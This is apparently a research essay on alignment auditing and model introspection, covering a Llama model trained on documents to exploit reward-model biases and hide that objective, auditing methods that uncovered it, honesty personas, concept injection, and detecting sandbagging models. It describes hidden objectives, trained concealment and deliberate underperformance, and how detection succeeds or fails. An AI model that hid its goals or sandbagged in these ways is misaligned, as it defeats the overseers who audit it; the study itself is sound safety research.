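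The United Nations University describes sparse autoencoders as a key factor in the successful audits. The autoencoders identified features that were active when the model considered its objective, even during harmless queries. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that the autoencoder in the original audit had been trained on the synthetic documents, which would have made it more likely to have a feature for the biases.

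Auditors also got around the concealment by making the model write the user's next message. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans", because only the assistant had learned to hide this information. These messages revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples, compared with 11.4% when the model was asked to continue a third-person description of the assistant. Neither technique worked on the Llama model after its third stage of training.

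People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI investigators that can play it repeatedly. A single investigator found the objective 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many investigators. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to these successes.

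Finding an objective in the training data is weaker evidence about what drives the model's answers than finding it in the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente et al., Anthropic, 2026) reports that the interpretability tools that did best in earlier rounds worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the data. In its new round, on the Haiku model, the auditor had no access to the data. It found the single motive 12% to 15% of the time when it could read descriptions of the model's activations, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The system that wrote the descriptions had not been trained on the data either.

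This is the best evidence from the audits that the model's activations carry information about its objective. But such descriptions are often wrong, and they may also fail to show why a model acted as it did. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Neither longer training nor better methods improved the results much, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would otherwise have done. We may therefore be unable to tell from a description that mentions reward models whether the model would have left out the chocolate if it had no interest in its score.

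For the Llama model, Sheshadri and colleagues used an autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. One feature, among the 20 with the highest total activation on the token that introduces the assistant's answer, was active where the model gave a country's population in brackets, used needless decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the documents' descriptions of the biases.

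They take this as a sign of a shared mechanism. The feature connects many of the habits, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects in the original Llama. To show that it is a common cause, researchers would have to disable it and check that the habits disappeared together.

### Sixteen habits and no objective

Shenoy and colleagues attached an introspection adapter to the Llama sycophant, asked it 100 general questions, and counted how many of its 52 behaviours it explicitly reported. It reported 16 with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported trying to get a high score from a reward model.

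Of the 16 behaviours the model named, 15 were among the 47 that the researchers had trained, and one was among the five held-out ones. This doesn't show that trained habits are easier to report. If the model had the same 32% chance of naming each held-out behaviour, it would name at most one of the five about half the time.

The adapter also tends to invent behaviours, so some of the 16 may be coincidences. Asking the original Llama the same questions with the same adapter would show how many of the 52 come up by chance.

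### Why the objective might be missing

Perhaps nothing in the model represents the objective. The general tendency a could simply be how strongly the weights connect "reward models like this" to "do this", just as a positive connection made the small comparing network buy the cheaper home. The model could then report its habits, and even what reward models like, but it would have no represented aim to report. An adapter or an honesty method might get it to repeat what the documents said about reward models, but not to express an aim that guided its answers.

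Alternatively, the model may represent the objective, but the adapter may not have learned to report objectives. Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter to describe one behaviour per model. "I add chocolate to recipes" describes a single behaviour, whereas "I do whatever reward models score highly" explains many. If this is the obstacle, an adapter trained on models that each have many habits and one aim should report the objective.

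The model may also represent the objective and suppress it. The third stage of training discouraged any mention of reward models but allowed the model to admit to a quirk and give a harmless reason for it. Even without an adapter, this would tend to produce a model that acknowledges its habits and leaves out the objective. If this explanation is right, undoing the third stage should be enough to make the model report the objective.

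Before the third stage, the model readily attributed its habits to reward-model biases. Training it to hide this knowledge seems unlikely to have erased the knowledge, which supports the view that the model was suppressing it.

But those confessions are weaker evidence of an objective than they appear. Sheshadri and colleagues counted any mention of reward-model biases as a confession, and the model was already confessing after the first stage, before they had trained it to exploit anything. It could have been repeating the documents. In the conversation about odds, it also denied having explicit rules and said its habits were patterns that had emerged from training. That answer explains its habits without stating a goal, as when someone says she is tidy because her parents were strict.

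### What an honest persona added

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome the Llama sycophant's concealment. They trained a LoRA adapter that stays off while the model answers a user. They then switch the adapter on, and an "honest persona" reviews the answer and passes or fails it.

To create the training examples, Dietz and colleagues gave a model the same task with neutral instructions and with instructions that encouraged misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw both versions and wrote the reviews, so it had information that a reader of the answer alone would not. None of the examples contained the sycophant's biases. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also left out every topic related to exploiting rewards, and overall accuracy was the same.

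They tested the persona on a mixture of clean answers and answers that showed one of the biases:

| Reviewer | Biased answers it failed | Clean answers it passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophant without the persona | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Original Llama | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Sycophant with the persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

Dietz and colleagues compare their 96% with a baseline of nearly 0%, but the sycophant without the persona scores 50% on the same measure because it passes every answer. The 96% measures how accurately the persona judged single answers, not how often it named the objective. The original Llama knew nothing about the biases and still caught almost half of the biased answers, perhaps because some of them, like chocolate in a salad dressing, look odd to anyone. Some of the remaining difference may come from training in how to review. Giving the original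 Llama the same training would show how much.

The reviews are more informative than the verdicts. In one, the persona said it had added a detail because "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". Many reviews cited the fictional Oxford study by name. Dietz and colleagues also activated the persona in an empty conversation and asked about its behaviour in other languages. It said it asked German speakers for tips and complimented Chinese speakers excessively. The review training included none of these facts, so they must have come from the sycophant's weights.

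The reviews show that the model's knowledge of the biases survived the third stage of training and that the model can still connect its habits with reward models. This makes it less likely that the introspection adapter's reports left out reward models because the model had nothing to report about them. But the reviews don't distinguish suppression from a limitation of that adapter, because split-personality training both encourages honesty and teaches the persona to explain why it did something, whereas the introspection adapter learned only to describe what a model does.

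The reviews also don't prove that the objective drives the answers. A model that had read the documents and noticed a population in brackets could work out the explanation afterwards, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. When Dietz and colleagues asked the persona directly about hidden objectives, it claimed to have one, which was to avoid discussing flaws in its training. This matches one of the 52 biases, not the aim behind all of them.

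On this evidence, the 52 habits are unlikely to be separate, and suppression probably explains at least part of the model's failure to report its objective. A single cause could still produce the habits without any state that represents the objective.

### An experiment that could decide

Sheshadri and colleagues kept a separate LoRA adapter for each stage of training and added them together at the end. Researchers could therefore remove the concealment and leave the rest of the model as it was. They could also train a new introspection adapter on models that each have many habits and one aim. The explanations predict different results for whether the model would state its objective:

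| Explanation | Concealment removed | New introspection adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective not represented | No | No | No |
| Old adapter reports only single behaviours | No | Yes | Yes |
| Objective suppressed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both obstacles present | No | No | Yes |

The new adapter might learn to report a shared aim for any model with many habits, even one without such an aim. To check, researchers could train a second sycophant with the same habits on different documents, which say that cooks like chocolate, programmers like certain variable names, and so on. If the adapter reported that this model also aims for high reward model scores, its report about the first model would be weak evidence of that model's aim.

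A model could answer "yes" just by repeating its documents, so the researchers would also need to test whether the aim guides its choices. They could train both sycophants on new documents saying that reward models now penalise chocolate. A model that pursues a high score should then stop adding chocolate to recipes, while one with a fixed habit should continue. They could also train other copies on documents saying that food critics now dislike chocolate, which should make no difference to a model that pursues only its score.

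That would show that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about reward models, but not that it represents the objective. As with the cheapest-home model, the researchers could instruct the original Llama to maximise a reward model's score and look for the state this produces. If the same state appeared in the sycophant without the instruction, and removing it ended both the trained and the held-out habits but left the model's knowledge of the biases intact, the model would very probably represent the objective. If they instead found a mechanism that produced all the habits without such a state, the first explanation would be right.

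### An objective that documents had described

The sycophant is an imperfect stand-in for a model with an unstated goal. Its training documents described the biases and connected them with reward models, and many of its training answers came from a model that had been instructed to maximise the score. The cheapest-home model's training included no description of its rule. The AuditBench models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained on documents also confessed more readily than those they trained on examples. The honest persona's success is therefore weak evidence that it could uncover a rule like the cheapest-home model's.

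Researchers can't just leave out the documents, because the model could not exploit the held-out biases without having read about them. They could train a model only on scored answers, then describe a new bias in a prompt and vary whose preference the prompt says it is, as in the experiment with the news articles. If the model adopted the preference mainly when the prompt attributed it to a reward model, it would have learned the objective from the scores alone. The researchers could then ask the model what it was trying to do, knowing it had never read the answer.

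## What a report, or its absence, is evidence of

Suppose someone asks the cheapest-home model what it looks for in a home, and it answers, "I always pick the cheapest one." The answer is right, but there are several ways the model could have come to give it:

- It read a description of the rule in training and is repeating it.
- It noticed a pattern in recommendations it had already made in the same conversation.
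- It guessed. Most buyers care about price, so "cheapest" is a reasonable guess about anyone.
- The state that drives its choices also shaped its answer.

Only the last of these is access to the rule. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets similar conditions for a report that shows introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, but not through the model's own outputs. The model must also have registered the state before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, "I am thinking about love" fails this last condition. The risk-seeking models' self-descriptions might fail it too, if Wang and colleagues are right that the same influence makes a model more likely both to choose the risky lottery and to say "risk".

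### Repeating the training data

A report that only repeats the training data should not depend on whether the model has learned anything from that data. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this on the model that switches to French when given a marker. They saved copies of the model at five points in its training and made a new SAR adapter for each copy, using the same procedure.

At steps 10 and 100, when the model had learned little or none of the behaviour, the adapters reported correctly on at most 8% of the questions. From step 120 onwards, when the disposition's strength was at least 0.70, they reported correctly on more than half. An adapter that just repeated the data should have done about equally well throughout.

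This is good evidence that the reports depend on something the model acquired along with the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model has access to its rule. Once the model has learned to answer in French, the direction that SAR keeps active probably carries some information about French, and an adapter that only translated this direction into words would produce the same jump. The experiment also tested only one behaviour.

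### What an outsider could have worked out

A model can learn about itself by reading what it has just written, as anyone else could. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models write sentences, such as a factual or crazy one about elephants, then judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that a different model, given the same prompt and sentence, could judge the temperature just as well. Researchers can rule out this source for the cheapest-home model by asking about its rule in a fresh conversation, where it has no earlier choices to read.

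Guessing is harder to rule out, because a model knows a lot about how AI systems behave in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran models through nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pushback and lying under pressure. They then showed each model the exact test questions and asked it to predict how often it would show each behaviour. The table compares those predictions with some alternatives.

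| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation with its behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answers about itself | 0.24 |
| Its answers about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Overall, then, the models' answers about themselves were no better than their answers about AI in general. Some of the evaluations could reveal little self-knowledge, because all the models behaved alike. The models differed much more in two tests of whether they break company policies, and in those tests their answers about themselves did beat their general ones (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves did about as well (0.24 and 0.21).

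An auditor can check for guessing by asking the pre-fine-tuning model the same question, as Plunkett and colleagues did. An unusual rule also helps, since any model could output "I look for a low price."

Blandfort and Pawar also found that, for harmful behaviours, models gave rates for themselves that were 0.15 lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. An admission of a fault is therefore somewhat better evidence than a denial of one, at least in a model that nobody has trained to confess. An introspection adapter trained on many harmful models may have the opposite bias.

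### Whether a model predicts itself best

If a model has access to itself that others lack, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can, even one trained on records of that behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about replies they had not yet written. For instance, they might show a model a list of animals and ask what the second letter of its reply would be if it had to name the next one. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on correct answers about itself and GPT-4o on correct answers about Llama, then tested both on new kinds of prompt.

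Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. A possible explanation is that the models simulate themselves. If asked for the second letter of the word it would say after "Near the summits of Mount", a model might work out internally that it would say "Fuji" and then find the second letter.

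Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that Llama might predict Llama better simply because it is more similar to itself than GPT-4o is. Their own study of 21 models therefore included near-twins, which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. For pairs of sentences S₁ and S₂, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's preference as

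log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

and compared it with the preference the model expressed when they asked which sentence was better. A model that can introspect should describe its own preferences better than it describes its twin's. Once the researchers allowed for similarity, they found no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting words.

This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, who had trained their models to answer questions about themselves. An auditor also doesn't need a model to predict itself better than a twin can. Two copies of the cheapest-home model, trained from different random starts, could predict each other perfectly, and each might still be using its own rule to report on itself.

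An auditor needs to know whether a model's reports change when the model does. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, which changed how it responded to other prompts. They gave it no further training in self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

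Self-simulation is less useful for reporting goals. The cheapest-home model could use it to predict which of five homes it would pick, but to find its rule that way, it would have to simulate several choices and compare them. Binder and colleagues also found no advantage for self-prediction on a behavior much closer to the dispositions auditors care about than the second letter of a reply is. They asked whether a model would abandon its answer if a user said "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

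### Planting a thought

Researchers can also create an internal state themselves, so they know what a correct report would be. Lindsey, who calls this concept injection, made a steering vector for a word such as "bread" from a Claude model's activations on "Tell me about bread". Lindsey then warned the model that someone might inject a thought, added the vector about two thirds of the way through the network, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

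A response counted as a success only if the model said it had noticed a thought before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released Claude models never claimed to notice an injected thought.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on goals. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as its own if Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word. The model's answers about its intentions therefore depended on its earlier activations and not just on the text, so a model can sincerely claim an intention that somebody else planted.

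One problem with asking "Do you detect an injected thought?" is that an injection might make the model more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey tested Opus 4.1 on unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no such effect. Small models are different. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured the effect of an injection on Llama 3.1 8B as

shift = (score for "Yes" − score for "No") with the injection − the same difference without it

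Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift for the question about injected thoughts was almost exactly the same as the shift for questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", with a correlation of 0.999. A "yes" from this model was therefore not evidence that it had detected anything.

Hahami and colleagues used tests where a bias towards "yes" can't help. In one, the model has to say which of several numbered sentences the researchers altered internally. In the other, it has to say which of two sentences they altered more strongly, and they then swap the strengths to cancel out any preference for one position. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), which used the first test earlier, reported up to 88% accuracy with ten sentences. Hahami and colleagues found that a model with only a billion weights did no better than chance on it, but that training on the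 test raised its average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%. They also say the improvement carried over to comparing strengths. Average accuracy there rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although the trained model did reach 100% at its best settings.

Finding the altered sentence may not require much introspection. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* found that a linear probe on a network with random weights could pick the altered sentence out of nine in 37.2% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The alteration leaves a trace that is easy to detect even before training. A model that can detect this trace may still be unable to report a rule that training has spread through its weights.

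Models may also detect that something has happened without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest openly available models. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B claimed to notice an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses, but it did not name the right concept in more than 13.9% at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. A bias towards answering "yes" probably caused some of its detections. At one setting, it agreed in 16.3% of coherent responses that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. But at that setting it claimed to have an injected thought of its own more often than it agreed to this or any other false claim tested.

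If learned rules work in the same way, a model could correctly report that something skews its choices but fabricate the details, much as some of SAR's reports described a made-up trigger.

### Three causes of silence

Suppose the cheapest-home model has clearly learned its rule but doesn't mention price when asked about it. This silence is very weak evidence that the model lacks access to the rule. If models with access mention their rule only 10% of the time when simply asked, and models without access never do, silence multiplies the odds of access by 0.9.

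The model might be silent because it doesn't represent the rule at all. It might represent the rule in a form that its mechanisms for speaking can't use. Or it might know the rule and withhold it. In an ideal case, three interventions would tell these apart:

| What researchers do | Rule not represented | Represented but not connected to speech | Known and withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a state that stands for the rule and drives the choice | They find none | They find one | They find one |
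| Remove the model's tendency to refuse or deny | Still silent | Still silent | It reports the rule |
| Retrain the rule into earlier layers | Still silent | It reports the rule | It still denies the rule |

Kutsyk and Zieliński, following earlier work, say that a model knows hidden information if it sometimes reports that information under some conditions. Auditors looking for withheld knowledge therefore vary the conditions. For example, they can use honesty training, as Li and colleagues did, or remove the concealment adapter if the model has a separate one.

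*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that some features in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B promote the answer "no" by default. When researchers inject a concept, earlier features respond by suppressing these later ones, which lets the model say yes. When the researchers removed a direction in the activations that they associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% of injections, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A single trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, without adding false alarms.

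The model therefore failed to report much of what it could detect. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in larger models. When these models denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, but the late layers then reversed this.

"Withheld" may be too strong a word here, since it suggests a decision to hide something. Developers train assistants to deny having thoughts, so a model could deny an injected thought out of habit. Even with the habit removed, the model both detected and named the injected concept in only 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

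*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* describes a case where withholding is an unlikely explanation for a model's wrong answers. Early in the main training of OLMo 3 32B, a probe could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. Nobody had yet trained this model to refuse anything. By the end of its main training it answered correctly 89.6% of the time, so it had learned to use information that was already there. Even then, accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the alteration at layer 6 instead of layer 0. Atkinson and colleagues' models likewise reported a preference much better when training had put it in the early layers.

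Retraining a rule into earlier layers gives an imperfect diagnosis, though, because the retrained model might represent the rule even if the original didn't.

Researchers can also separate willingness from ability by writing the start of the answer themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* did this with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", which leaves the model only the concept to fill in. For the cheapest-home model, the opening could be "The one thing I always look for is". Any model will finish this sentence, and many would finish it with "a good price", so researchers would also have to try it on models trained to buy the largest or newest home. If each model completed it with its own rule, the models had the information and needed only the opening to state it. If they all gave the same answer, that answer was just a guess.

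If the model still does not report the rule after all of this, it may not represent the rule. The evidence for that would be much stronger if researchers could also explain the model's choices without any such representation.

### What one report of sandbagging is worth

Auditors often don't have time for these experiments and have to judge a model from an adapter's answers. One thing they look for is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. The UK AI Security Institute built two sandbagging models for an exercise in which ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. When Shenoy and colleagues attached an introspection adapter to these models, 33.0% of the responses claimed some form of sandbagging, versus 15.8% for comparable AuditBench models, which don't sandbag.

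Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is sandbagging, and a single response from the adapter says that it is. By Bayes' theorem, the probability is now

(0.10 × 0.330) / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

The report nearly doubles the probability, but the model is still about four times as likely to be innocent.

If a model's responses to repeated questioning were independent, each further claim of sandbagging would multiply the odds by 0.330/0.158, or about 2.1. Five claims in a row would raise the probability to 82%, and ten to 99%.

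But all the responses come from the same model with the same adapter, so whatever caused one false report is likely to cause the next. As an extreme example, suppose that the adapter claims sandbagging in 79% of responses for one group of models and never for the rest. If the group includes 42% of sandbagging models and 20% of innocent ones, the average rates are still about 33% and 16%. The first claim shows that the model is in this group, which raises the probability of sandbagging to 19%. Further claims don't change that probability, because the auditor already knows that the model is in the group.

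In practice, false reports cluster by model. When Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the introspection adapter on eight models, at least 99% of its responses described a false behaviour for two of them, while almost none did for another two. Asking the worst two repeatedly would have produced nearly all false reports.

It is therefore better to treat a model's overall rate as one measurement and compare it with the rates for many other models. Innocent models average 15.8%. If their standard deviation were 5 percentage points, a rate of 33% would be striking, at 3.4 standard deviations above that average. If the standard deviation were 15 points, 33% would be unremarkable. Shenoy and colleagues say that their baseline comes from a limited set of models and that a broader set might show more variation. They also had no harmless fine-tuned models for comparison.

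The 33.0% comes from only two sandbaggers. The adapter's descriptions usually got the details wrong. One, for instance, was that a model answers questions about current events incorrectly unless the user gives a password, which is how its training examples had described sandbagging. The adapter may have detected sandbagging and defaulted to a familiar description, much as Qwen defaulted to "apple". Or it may have responded to some unrelated feature that these models share with the sandbaggers in its training set.

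### How people explain their choices

People also misreport why they choose things. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked, nearly all denied that it mattered.

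Language models have made a similar mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct answer to every example question in a prompt was the first option. Models then tended to choose the first option too, but generally gave other reasons for the choice.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour using shared beliefs about why people act as they do. Their evidence was that people who only heard about an experiment tended to give the same explanations as participants. Blandfort and Pawar applied the same logic by comparing models' answers about themselves with their answers about AI in general, and got much the same result.

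Several psychologists thought Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that participants usually see only one version of an experiment, so they can't make the comparison that reveals the cause. The experimenters knew that position mattered because they could compare the choices of many shoppers. The cheapest-home model is in a similar situation, because its rule is a pattern across many conversations and it normally processes one conversation at a time.

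In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested that the shoppers may even have been right. A shopper who compares the pairs from left to right, and switches to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good, will end up with the last one. She is choosing by quality, and her preference for the right-hand side is a by-product of the order in which she looks. Cummins would call that preference control-implicit, and a shopper who denied having a rule about position would be telling the truth.

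Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of a self-report depends on when and how the question is worded and asked. People report quite accurately what they are attending to during a task, but if asked later why they did something, they may have to reconstruct the answer. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more about their own plans than observers do. If the cheapest-home model represents "choose the cheapest" while it compares homes, that rule is like a plan, and we might expect the model to be able to report it. If the rule is only encoded, it is more like the effect of position on the shoppers.

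Researchers could interrupt the model after it has read the listings but before it has recommended a home, and ask what it is looking for, so that it can't infer the answer from its own recommendation. They could also ask the question in an empty conversation, and repeat both tests on the model from before fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model named its rule only when interrupted, that would suggest the rule becomes available to it while it is choosing, and that auditors who question it at any other time will miss it.
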